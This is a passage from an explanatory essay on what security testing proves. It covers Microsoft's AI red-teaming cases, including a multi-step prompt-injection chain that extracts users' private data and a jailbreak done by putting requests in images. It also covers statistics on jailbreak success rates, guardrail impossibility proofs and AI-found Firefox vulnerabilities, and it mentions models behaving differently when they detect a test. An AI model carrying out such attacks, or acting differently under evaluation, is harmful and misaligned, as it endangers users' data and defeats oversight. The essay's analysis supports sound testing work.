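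The team found that simple methods often worked at least as well as gradient-based ones. One model that accepted both text and pictures usually refused harmful requests in writing, but often complied when the testers put them in a picture. In another operation, the testers combined several steps into an attack that a test of the model alone would have missed. They used a less common language to get the model to reveal the names of internal functions, then used prompt injection to make it write a program that called them, and finally ran the program to extract users' private data.

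In a third case, the flaw was in the software around the model. An application that processed videos with AI relied on an outdated video component, which an attacker could exploit with a specially made file to reach the company's internal systems. A vulnerability scan might have caught the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues worry that teams who concentrate on jailbreaks will overlook such ordinary flaws. They selected their cases from the company's own products, so the cases don't show how common each kind of flaw is.

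Microsoft's testers have also posed as users who aren't trying to misuse a chatbot, such as people who are grieving or thinking of hurting themselves, to see whether it would make things worse. This stretches the idea of an attack, but a chatbot can fail these users without anyone trying to break it, and that is arguably worse than giving a harmful answer to someone who worked hard to get one.

Programs do much of the repetitive work. Microsoft built a free tool called PyRIT, which generates variations of a prompt, runs attacks such as tree search and scores the answers. People still choose what to test and decide whether an answer is harmful, which can depend on the language and country. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, the English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. The team did not know whether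 this would hold for languages with less text to train on. Microsoft has since begun working with universities and regional experts through an External Red Team Alliance (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

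## What does it prove when the attackers find nothing?

Suppose the payroll company hires testers for two weeks, and they fail to read any payslips or redirect any salaries. Their report lists everything they tried but no vulnerabilities. This is a null result, a test in which no attack succeeded. The company's directors want to tell the employees that the server is secure.

### One success against many failures

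If the testers had read one payslip without authorization, they would have proved that the server was insecure. Their failure is harder to interpret, because either there is no flaw or they missed it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1976 that testing can show that a program has bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Cynthia Irvine (2000), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, applied his remark to malicious code in *Security: Where Testing Fails*.

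Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that one break-in refutes the claim that a set of safeguards is sufficient. But no observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure, or that it needs some further safeguard, because the break-in may not have happened yet. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, which doesn't refute the advice that such passwords are unsafe. He worried that organisations therefore keep adding safeguards and never find evidence that would justify dropping one. A red team that finds nothing can't show them that a safeguard was unnecessary.

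Herley's argument applies only to claims with no time limit. The claim that somebody will guess his password within a year can turn out to be false. The payroll company could likewise make a narrower claim, for example that two experienced testers with an employee's account cannot read a colleague's payslip within ten working days. Its null result supports that claim fairly well, though other testers might have done better.

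Several writers have compared security claims to scientific theories, which experiments can refute but never prove. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop as the philosopher Karl Popper thought theories do, with each counterexample leading to a better version. But scientists trust a theory more after it survives a hard test. It is also reasonable to trust a system more after an attack on it fails, though it is hard to work out how much more.

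### A trap door with a secret password

In some cases, it proves almost nothing when the attackers find nothing. Irvine imagined an operating system in which a saboteur had hidden a trap door that gives complete control of the machine to anyone who types one particular eight-character user name and then one particular eight-character password. Each character has 256 possible values, so there are about 10^19 possible names and as many passwords, and a tester who knows nothing about the trap door would have to try about 10^38 pairs. Irvine assumed a billion machines, each running ten million tests a second, and calculated with rounded figures that they would need 10^14 years, or 10,000 times the age of the universe.

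Karger and Schell made a similar calculation about the key to their own trap door in Multics. Irvine also considered where a saboteur would hide the code. In her example, the saboteur leaves the login program unchanged and alters the software that runs the sound card so that it monitors what the user types. The saboteur also encrypts the secret name and password. White-box testers would probably read the login program first and find nothing wrong with it.

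A tester who typed names and passwords at random would get in about once in 10^38 attempts, but the saboteur gets in every time. A success rate therefore depends on who chooses the inputs. Statistics are most useful for failures that occur at a fairly steady rate without anyone knowing a secret, such as a chatbot occasionally giving a harmful answer to a request it normally refuses.

### The rule of three

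Suppose a tester sends a chatbot n harmful requests, and each independently has probability p of getting a harmful answer. The chatbot handles each request safely with probability 1 − p, so it handles all n safely with probability (1 − p)^n. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time therefore has a 37% chance of giving no harmful answers to 100 requests (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

After a null result, the tester wants to know how high p could still be. By convention, statisticians reject any rate at which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't reject satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 requests without a harmful answer, the tester can reject rates above about 1%, and after 3,000, rates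 above about 0.1%.

Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs applied this rule to safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). One of her examples is AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. She calculated that if a model gives no harmful answers, its rate of harmful answers is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. This means that a model with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.57%.

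A model with a much lower rate can still do a lot of harm. If it gives a harmful answer to one request in 10,000, it passes the test of 520 requests 94.9% of the time. A service that received a million such requests a day would then give about 100 harmful answers daily. Kaur calculated the chance of passing for tests of several sizes:

| True rate of harmful answers | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests | 100,000 requests |
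|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time almost always fails a test of 520 requests, so a clean result is good evidence that a model's rate is below 1%. But the same test can hardly distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero. For help with building weapons that could kill many people, even 1 in 10,000 might be too high.

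The amount of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. The regulator also thinks the model is equally likely to be unsafe, with a certain rate of harmful answers, or safe, with half that rate. Kaur calculated how many harmless answers in a row the regulator should require before allowing the release. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, the regulator should require 915. If it is 1 in 10,000, the number rises to about 92,000.

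A single harmful answer proves that the model can give one, but it may also be reassuring about how often this happens. A model that gives harmful answers at a rate of 1% should give about five in 520 requests, so getting only one favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%. Getting none also favours the lower rate, and Kaur claims that it provides 1.4 times as much evidence as getting one.

### How well a test separates good models from bad

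The testers could also use an adaptive attack on the chatbot. To weigh a failed attack of this kind, Kaur compares how often it would succeed against an unacceptable model (q1) and against an acceptable one (q0). She calls the gap between these rates discrimination and measures it in bits. A null result is worth log2((1 − q0)/(1 − q1)) bits, and each bit doubles the odds that the model is acceptable.

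Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. The attack is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unacceptable one (90% versus 10%), so a failure provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was acceptable should be 90% confident after the attack fails.

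Kaur compares this with a fixed list of 520 requests used to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A clean result provides only 0.38 bits of evidence and raises the same person's confidence from 50% to about 56%. The list would need about 4,400 requests to provide as much evidence as one failed attack.

The comparison is rather unfair to the fixed list. Kaur made up the figures of 90% and 10% to illustrate her formula, but she used the list for the difficult task of separating two low rates that are close together. If those rates were 1% and 0.01%, a clean result on the same 520 requests would be worth about 7.5 bits. Her formula shows that the value of adaptive attacks as evidence depends on both success rates, and test reports usually give only one. It doesn't show that adaptive attacks are better evidence in general.

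An attack with a high success rate can be useless as a test. If it succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 90% of acceptable ones, perhaps because the scoring rule counts harmless answers as harmful, a failure is equally likely with either kind of model and provides no evidence about which kind it is. If the rate for acceptable models is 85% instead, a failure provides only about 0.6 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable.

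Kaur also warns against counting every message in an adaptive attack as a separate trial. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, and the chatbot refuses them all. With n = 100, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3%. But if the tester began with a wrong idea about the chatbot's weakness, all 100 messages may have failed for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. With n = 1, the equation (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 95%, so another campaign of the same kind could still have a 95% chance of success. For a second trial, a different tester has to start over without seeing the first tester's notes. After five such failed campaigns, the upper limit is still 45%.

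This is probably Kaur's most important point for a company that pays for a red team exercise. Two weeks of work may involve thousands of separate actions, but statistically it is closer to one trial than to thousands.

### Testing the testers

To estimate the success rate against unacceptable models, Kaur recommends running the same attack on a model known to have the problem, which she calls a positive control. The payroll company could similarly give its testers a copy of the server from before the payslip flaw was repaired. If they miss the flaw there, finding nothing on the real server is weak evidence that it is secure.

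According to Kaur, AI developers often build models that would serve as references, but almost none report how often their attacks succeed against these models. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for this rate, so that any error makes the null result look weaker.

A reference can also be too easy, as the flaws planted in curl for the AI Cyber Challenge may have been. A tester who finds such flaws may still miss subtler ones. The reference will also make the attack look more effective than it was if the tested model behaves differently when it detects a test and the reference model doesn't.

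### What the calculations assume

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Lists of harmful requests often contain many rewordings of the same few ideas, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. As a rough correction, statisticians divide the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each idea and ρ is the correlation between results for the same idea. With 25 versions of each idea and a correlation of only 0.1, they divide by 3.4, so the 520 requests count as about 153 and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation itself for exact limits.

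What counts as a trial also matters. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 described a test with 328 prompts. For four of them, or 1.2%, the model gave an answer that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. Kaur points out that users would care about the rate per answer, because answers are what they receive, and nobody can calculate that rate from the card. In a preliminary review of nine safety documents from AI developers, she found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

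The other assumption is that the test resembles real use. If users make a kind of request that the testers never tried, a clean result puts no upper limit on how often the model will fail on those requests. Kaur compared two public lists of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real users of chatbots. By her measures, requests within the lists were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. But most of those users weren't attacking anything, and she acknowledges the lists could still resemble what attackers send. To find out, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

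Irvine's trap door violates this assumption as badly as possible, because the testers have almost no chance of typing the secret password, which the saboteur always types.

### When two success rates can be compared

The same problems arise when someone compares the results of successful attacks. Suppose two teams test the clerks' language model with the same set of hidden instructions, each of which works on 1% of attempts. The first team tries each instruction once and reports an attack success rate of about 1%. The second tries each one 392 times, counts it as successful if it works at least once, and reports 98% (1 − 0.99^392). Both measurements are correct, and the model is equally vulnerable in both tests.

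*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) takes the number 392 from a real case. In an earlier study, researchers had compared two ways of jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2 and reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. For each request, their method sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, and a program picked the most promising of the 392 for scoring. The rival method got only one answer per request, so its lower rate doesn't show that it was worse.

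According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing rates makes sense only if they estimate the same quantity and measure it accurately. The 392 answers violate the first condition, as would comparing the two-year survival rate on one drug with the three-year survival rate on another.

The researchers tested repetition alone by sending 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller version of Llama 2, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the randomness of the answers turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the jailbreak may have added little beyond repetition. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond differently.

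An average success rate can also hide how a model responds to repeated requests. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80, while a second has a 20% chance of complying with each of the 100 each time it is asked. If testers make each request once, the success rate is about 20% for both models. If they make each request 50 times and count a single compliance as a success, the rate is still 20% for the first model but almost 100% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2. More randomness in the model's responses hardly changed the success rate for one attempt, except at the highest settings, but greatly raised the rate for 49 attempts.

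Scoring can create a difference between models where none exists. Suppose two models each give 50 harmful answers out of 100. An automatic judge correctly flags 38 of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 8 of its harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 46%. For the second model, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 15, so the rate is 60%. The judge classifies 80 of the 100 answers correctly in both cases, so reporting its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. In practice, researchers have found that Claude 2.1 refused in a distinctive way that their judges often mistook for compliance.

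The requests may also be the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of the ten requests about political activities in the study of 17 jailbreaks clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbade. They considered seven borderline and two clearly allowed. The study had reported success rates above 80% for this category on two OpenAI models, but a model hasn't failed when it answers an allowed question.

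Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft don't object to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure. If a tester gets the payroll model to send out the salary list, the company should act on it even without knowing how often the attack works.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Some refusals are closer to failure than others, but a null result doesn't show which. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, used these differences to predict failures that had not yet occurred. For each request, the researchers estimated the "elicitation probability", which is the probability that the model would give a particular harmful answer, even if it had never done so in the test.

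The worst request in a large collection is more dangerous than the worst in a small one, and Jones and colleagues found that the increase follows a regular pattern. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third while the number of requests grew tenfold. If that pattern continues, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1 in 60. An attacker who repeats that last request will probably succeed within 100 attempts.

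The researchers plotted −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the number of requests, which turned this pattern into a straight line. They fitted the line to the ten highest values in the test and extended it. The method relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to predict the worst among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. With an error that large, the true probability behind a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Just knowing that 900 requests had produced no failures would have given no forecast at all. Across all the combinations of sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts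 were within a factor of ten. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. With a simpler method that assumed a standard bell curve, 72% were too low.

The evidence covers increases of at most a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues think that forecasts for billions of requests would need only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 requests to a billion is an increase by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. A forecast based on ten values can also change a lot if the test happens to include one unusually dangerous request.

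Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence because this is quick to calculate, but a real model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers and correctly predicted, three times out of four, whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as those in the test, and that attackers don't learn from the model's replies. It may suit a developer who wants to know what millions of ordinary users will run into, but it is less useful against someone who studies the model and keeps adjusting the attack. Jones and colleagues point out that an adaptive search has the opposite weakness, because it can find failures too rare ever to occur in normal use.

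In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a single request produces a harmful answer, using fewer answers than direct sampling would need. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then collect answers from this unsafe version and weight each one by how much less likely the original model is to write it. With 500 answers they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from the original model would usually include no harmful ones. The technique requires white-box access, and testers still have to think of the right requests to test.

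### Vassilev's proof

All these methods estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, tried to show instead that a successful attack always exists. Help Net Security reported his work under the headline *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. Guardrails here are safeguards that decide whether to allow a request.

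In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2025), Vassilev starts with a policy that blocks certain requests and first argues that there are infinitely many such requests. If there were a longest one, somebody could add a harmless sentence about the weather and ask the model to ignore it, which would create a longer request that the policy should also block.

He then considers a checker, a program that confirms a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. He focuses on statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer prints request x". Only finitely many programs are that short, and each prints at most one request, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked requests.

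Suppose the checker could confirm one of these statements. Then someone could write a program that goes through all blocked requests and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some request x, then prints x. The program consists of some fixed instructions and the number n. Writing down n takes few bits (20 are enough for a million), so if n is large, the whole program is shorter than n bits. But it prints x, which contradicts the confirmed statement that no program that short can do so. The checker therefore can't confirm any of these statements once n is large enough, even though infinitely many are true. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin used this reasoning in 1974 to prove a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement.

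Vassilev's proof doesn't support the conclusion that some request will get past any policy. The checker can't confirm how long a program has to be to print the request, but a guardrail doesn't need that length to determine whether to block the request. By Vassilev's own definition, the policy already blocks the requests in the proof.

A guardrail that refuses every request is a counterexample to the headline, since no request can get past it. Vassilev doesn't discuss this case directly. He comes closest in his version of the proof for real models, which accept requests only up to a certain length, so the number of blocked requests is finite. In that version, a set of short programs might be able to print every blocked request. The statement about x would then be false, and the checker would not confirm it. Vassilev counts his theorem as satisfied in this case, even though no harmful request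 would have gotten through.

A guardrail that blocks everything is useless, so the question is whether one can stop everything harmful and still allow everything harmless. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) answers a precise version of this question. An AI model submits programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one could ever perform a forbidden action. The gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it performs the action. To confirm that a program is safe, it would have to establish that the program will never perform the action.

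One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the 18th century. He shows that no gatekeeper that requires checkable evidence can approve all safe programs and no unsafe ones. It can keep out every unsafe program if it also refuses some safe ones. The Linux component that checks certain extensions before they run works this way.

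Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe one, not counting a few programs he couldn't classify. The gatekeeper's problem comes from programs written to defeat it. His theorem doesn't transfer directly to chatbots, because harmful requests have no exact definition, unlike forbidden actions in a program.

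Even a correct proof that every useful guardrail can be beaten would not show how hard it is to beat one. For example, anyone who guesses the key can read a message encrypted with AES. But nobody can try every key, because even the shortest AES key has 128 bits, which allows about 3 × 10^38 possibilities, the same number as for the user name and password in Irvine's trap door.

Vassilev says that his proof doesn't show attackers how to write a successful request. According to Help Net Security, he described the aim as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". His proof doesn't show how close AI developers are to that state. The contest on AI agents in late 2025, in which attacks succeeded against every model, is better evidence of how close they are.

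## Does fixing the flaws found make a system safer?

Most red team exercises find flaws, which the owner then repairs. Once the payroll company has added the missing check, employees can no longer read each other's payslips. But the repair helps less if many other flaws remain that a thief could use instead, or if a thief would never have found this one.

### One attacker and a million bugs

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson (2001), a Cambridge computer scientist and not the James Anderson who wrote up the 1972 Air Force study, described a case where years of repairs hardly help. He supposed that Windows 2000 had a million bugs, and that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000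 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which give him the equivalent of ten million hours of testing a year.

With a million bugs that each turn up once per billion hours, a tester finds one bug per 1,000 hours. Paddy therefore finds one in a year, and Brian finds 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 1% chance that Brian has found Paddy's. Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and a chance of 10%, both ten times what his inputs give. He also wrote that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, but the chance by then is only about 10% (1 − e^−0.1), and Brian would need 69 years to make it 50%. These mistakes overstate the defender's chances, so the correct figures strengthen Anderson's argument. *Assurance and Sustainability* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of his textbook, reuses the example with different inputs and correct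 arithmetic.

| | 2001, as printed | 2001, recalculated | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's hours a year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Defender's hours a year | 10 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Bugs the attacker finds | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Bugs the defender finds | 100,000 | 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| Chance that the defender has found a given one of the attacker's bugs | 10% | 1% | about 10% |

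Brian's work also makes Paddy's next search slightly harder. If Brian repairs all 10,000 bugs, Paddy needs about 1,010 hours instead of 1,000 to find another one.

Most bugs are useless to an attacker, and Anderson considered what would happen if only 1% of them affected security. Paddy, the attacker, would then need 100 volunteers to find one useful bug a year. But the chance that Brian, the defender, had found the same bug would still be 1%, because it depends on how long he has tested, not on how many bugs there are.

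The example assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find and that Paddy and Brian search independently. If people tend to find the same bugs, Brian's chances are much better. They also improve if the program has few enough flaws that repairs can eliminate them.

### Is the supply running out?

If repairs noticeably reduce the number of flaws left, people should find fewer in a given version of a program as it gets older. Eric Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for such a decline in ICAT, a US government database of vulnerabilities. He took the programs with the most entries and looked up when the affected versions had come out, which let him date 1,391 vulnerabilities.

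Rescorla followed Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 from their release and found no convincing decline in the rate of vulnerability discovery in any of them. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered a program, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Discoveries did fall with age when he pooled all the data, but he thought this was at least partly an illusion, because a program released in 2000 can't have a five-year-old vulnerability in 2002. Even the pooled curve fell slowly. Rescorla gave its half-life as 2.5 years in one place and about three and a half in another, while his fitted curve implies 2.8 years (48.6 months × ln 2).

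He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, but they could not rule out a decline either. The downward trend in three of the four products could have been due to chance, and one of those three had only 39 vulnerabilities.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) thought ICAT was too imprecise for this purpose, so in *Milk or Wine* they studied one operating system in detail, OpenBSD, whose developers had long given priority to security. They started from version 2.3, released in May 1998, collected the vulnerabilities reported over the next seven and a half years, and traced each one through the source code to the version where it first appeared.

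Of 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in version 2.3. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline (the paper's figures are one short of the total). According to the one model that fitted the data well, reports of these old vulnerabilities came about every 20 days at the start and every 42 days at the end. The model also estimated that people had found 68% of them, which would leave about 40. The decline was slow, since people took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old vulnerabilities.

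Ozment and Schechter objected that ICAT often leaves out the older versions that a vulnerability affects. This error doesn't explain why Rescorla found so little decline, because it makes vulnerabilities look younger than they are, which, as he pointed out, should exaggerate a decline. Perhaps the systems themselves differed. OpenBSD's developers were unusually keen to find flaws, and a decline there doesn't imply one in Windows.

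Neither study could measure how hard people were searching. If vulnerability hunters lose interest in old code, reports fall even though the flaws remain. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people who contributed security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. The additional people may have found more flaws, or they may have joined because there were more flaws to fix, so the number of reports alone is weak evidence of how many flaws remain.

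Longer records mostly support Ozment and Schechter. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020, and concluded that both programs had become less vulnerable. But they also found that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, a large study of open-source programs that Dana (2024) quoted in an online discussion, likewise found no evidence that programmers were introducing significantly fewer vulnerabilities. A program that keeps growing can therefore gain new flaws while developers fix its old ones.

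### Would an attacker have found the same flaw?

Rescorla also asked whether finders should report flaws at all. When a vendor releases a patch, attackers learn about the flaw and can use it against everyone who hasn't installed the patch. If the finder keeps quiet, the flaw does harm only when an attacker discovers it independently.

Let C_pub be the damage attackers do after the announcement, C_priv the damage they do in secret if they find the flaw first, and p the chance that they do. Announcing the flaw leads to damage of C_pub. Keeping quiet leads to average damage of p × (C_priv + C_pub), because secret attacks eventually become known and public ones follow. Announcing is better only if p × (C_priv + C_pub) exceeds C_pub. If secret attacks do half as much damage as public ones, p has to be above two thirds.

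This argument doesn't apply to the payslip flaw, because the payroll company can repair its own server in an afternoon without telling anyone. C_pub is therefore close to zero, and the repair is worth making even if p is tiny. Rescorla was writing about software that many people have to update for themselves. He acknowledged that private repairs would change the calculation, and that automatic updates would make disclosure more attractive.

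The rediscovery rate matters a lot for software of that kind. A critic told Rescorla on a mailing list that, in his experience, different people often found the same bugs. Rescorla replied that nobody had studied the question enough.

Two 2017 studies gave very different estimates of how often someone else finds the same flaw within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years for flaws unknown to the vendors. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year, and that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and other software. They estimated that at least two parties independently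 discover 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year.

If a vendor repairs 200 flaws, somebody else would have found about 11 of them within a year at RAND's rate, or 30 to 40 at the higher rate. Repairing the rest takes nothing away from attackers in that year, though some of those repairs would matter later.

The two rates differ partly because the studies looked at different flaws. People who hunt for rewards often run similar tools on the same popular programs, so they find many of the same flaws. A group that collects exploits for secret use has a reason to look for flaws that others will miss. Both studies also undercount, since an attacker who finds a flaw and keeps quiet appears in neither. If the rates differ mainly because of the samples, repairs probably hurt ordinary criminals more than they hurt a spy agency with its own researchers.

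### The price of the next flaw

Some flaws are much easier to find than others, unlike in Anderson's example. Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk studied the consequences in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), using nearly 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time, but finding more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If each additional flaw found in a day doubles the number of machines needed, finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many machines, and finding twenty more takes about a million times as many.

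This happens because the fuzzer soon finds the flaws that many inputs trigger. After that, the extra machines mostly find the same flaws again, since a smaller share of inputs triggers each remaining one.

The result is discouraging for a defender who hopes to find every flaw, but an attacker with the same fuzzer faces the same difficulty. Once the defender has repaired the flaws that are easy to find, the attacker has to search for the harder ones. Repairs can therefore make an attack considerably harder even if many flaws remain. However, Böhme and Falk's result holds for a given fuzzer, and a different kind of tool may easily find flaws that the fuzzer could hardly ever reach.

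### 271 flaws in Firefox

In early 2026, Mozilla began using AI models to look for vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. A scan with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April, according to a company statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in total that month, up from the previous record of 76 in March, as The Decoder reported in *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. Outsiders had reported only 41 of the 423. Some of the flaws had been in Firefox for 15 or 20 years, despite fuzzing and repeated reviews.

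Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos as high severity. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* suggested that many of the 271 were minor, because Mozilla's official advisory credited Claude with only three of its more than 40 entries. That inference was probably wrong, since Mozilla groups many of the flaws it finds itself under a single entry. Even so, an attacker usually can't take over a computer with just one of these flaws and has to combine several.

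Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called the browser's defects "finite" (The Next Web, *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*) and said that defenders "can finally find them all" (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, 2026). He said Mozilla had previously aimed just to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. According to ETV Bharat's *Mozilla Uses Claude Mythos To Find Hundreds Of Bugs In Firefox Browser* (2026), Mozilla reasoned that attackers benefit when people can find flaws that machines can't, because an attacker can spend months of costly effort on a single flaw. If machines can find all of those flaws cheaply, the attacker loses this advantage.

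Anderson's own figures show that more testing on both sides could help defenders rather than simply preserve the attacker's advantage. Suppose that Paddy and Brian can each do 100 times as much testing. Paddy now finds 100 bugs a year. Brian, with a billion hours of testing, finds 63% of all the bugs in the first year, including about 63 of Paddy's. If he fixes everything he finds and nobody adds new bugs, only about 45 of the original million remain after ten years, and Paddy would then need about 220 years to find another one. This calculation is idealized, because real programs gain new bugs as they change, and their last bugs are harder to find than their first.

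Mozilla had not found them all by April. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had identified another 81 undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*. Some may have been in code written since April, and Mythos may have missed the others. The figures don't show how much the two models' abilities to find flaws overlap, because GPT-6 Cyber could no longer find the flaws that Mozilla had repaired. Mozilla could measure the overlap by running GPT-6 Cyber on the version of Firefox from before April. If it found most of the 271, the repairs probably removed many flaws that an attacker with a similar model would have used. If it found only a few, Mozilla's position would be closer to Brian's.

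### From the repair to the user's computer

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anybody until a programmer writes a fix and users install it. Mozilla has paid staff who could write hundreds of fixes in a month, and most copies of Firefox update themselves. Smaller projects such as curl struggle to keep up. Models can write fixes too, but people still have to check them, as they did with Claude Code's fixes for the AI Cyber Challenge flaws.

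Installing a repair often takes longer than writing it. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws that attackers were already exploiting in firewalls and other devices that connect companies' networks to the internet. The companies fully repaired only about 54% of these flaws during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

Models may also help attackers turn a published repair into an exploit sooner. EconoTimes reported OpenAI's claim that, in the company's own test, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and developed 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user greater privileges. If criminals can do the same, a company that takes a month to install updates is in more danger than before. In Rescorla's terms, AI may raise p, which makes repairs more valuable, but it may also raise C_pub for anyone who installs them late.

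### Penetrate and patch

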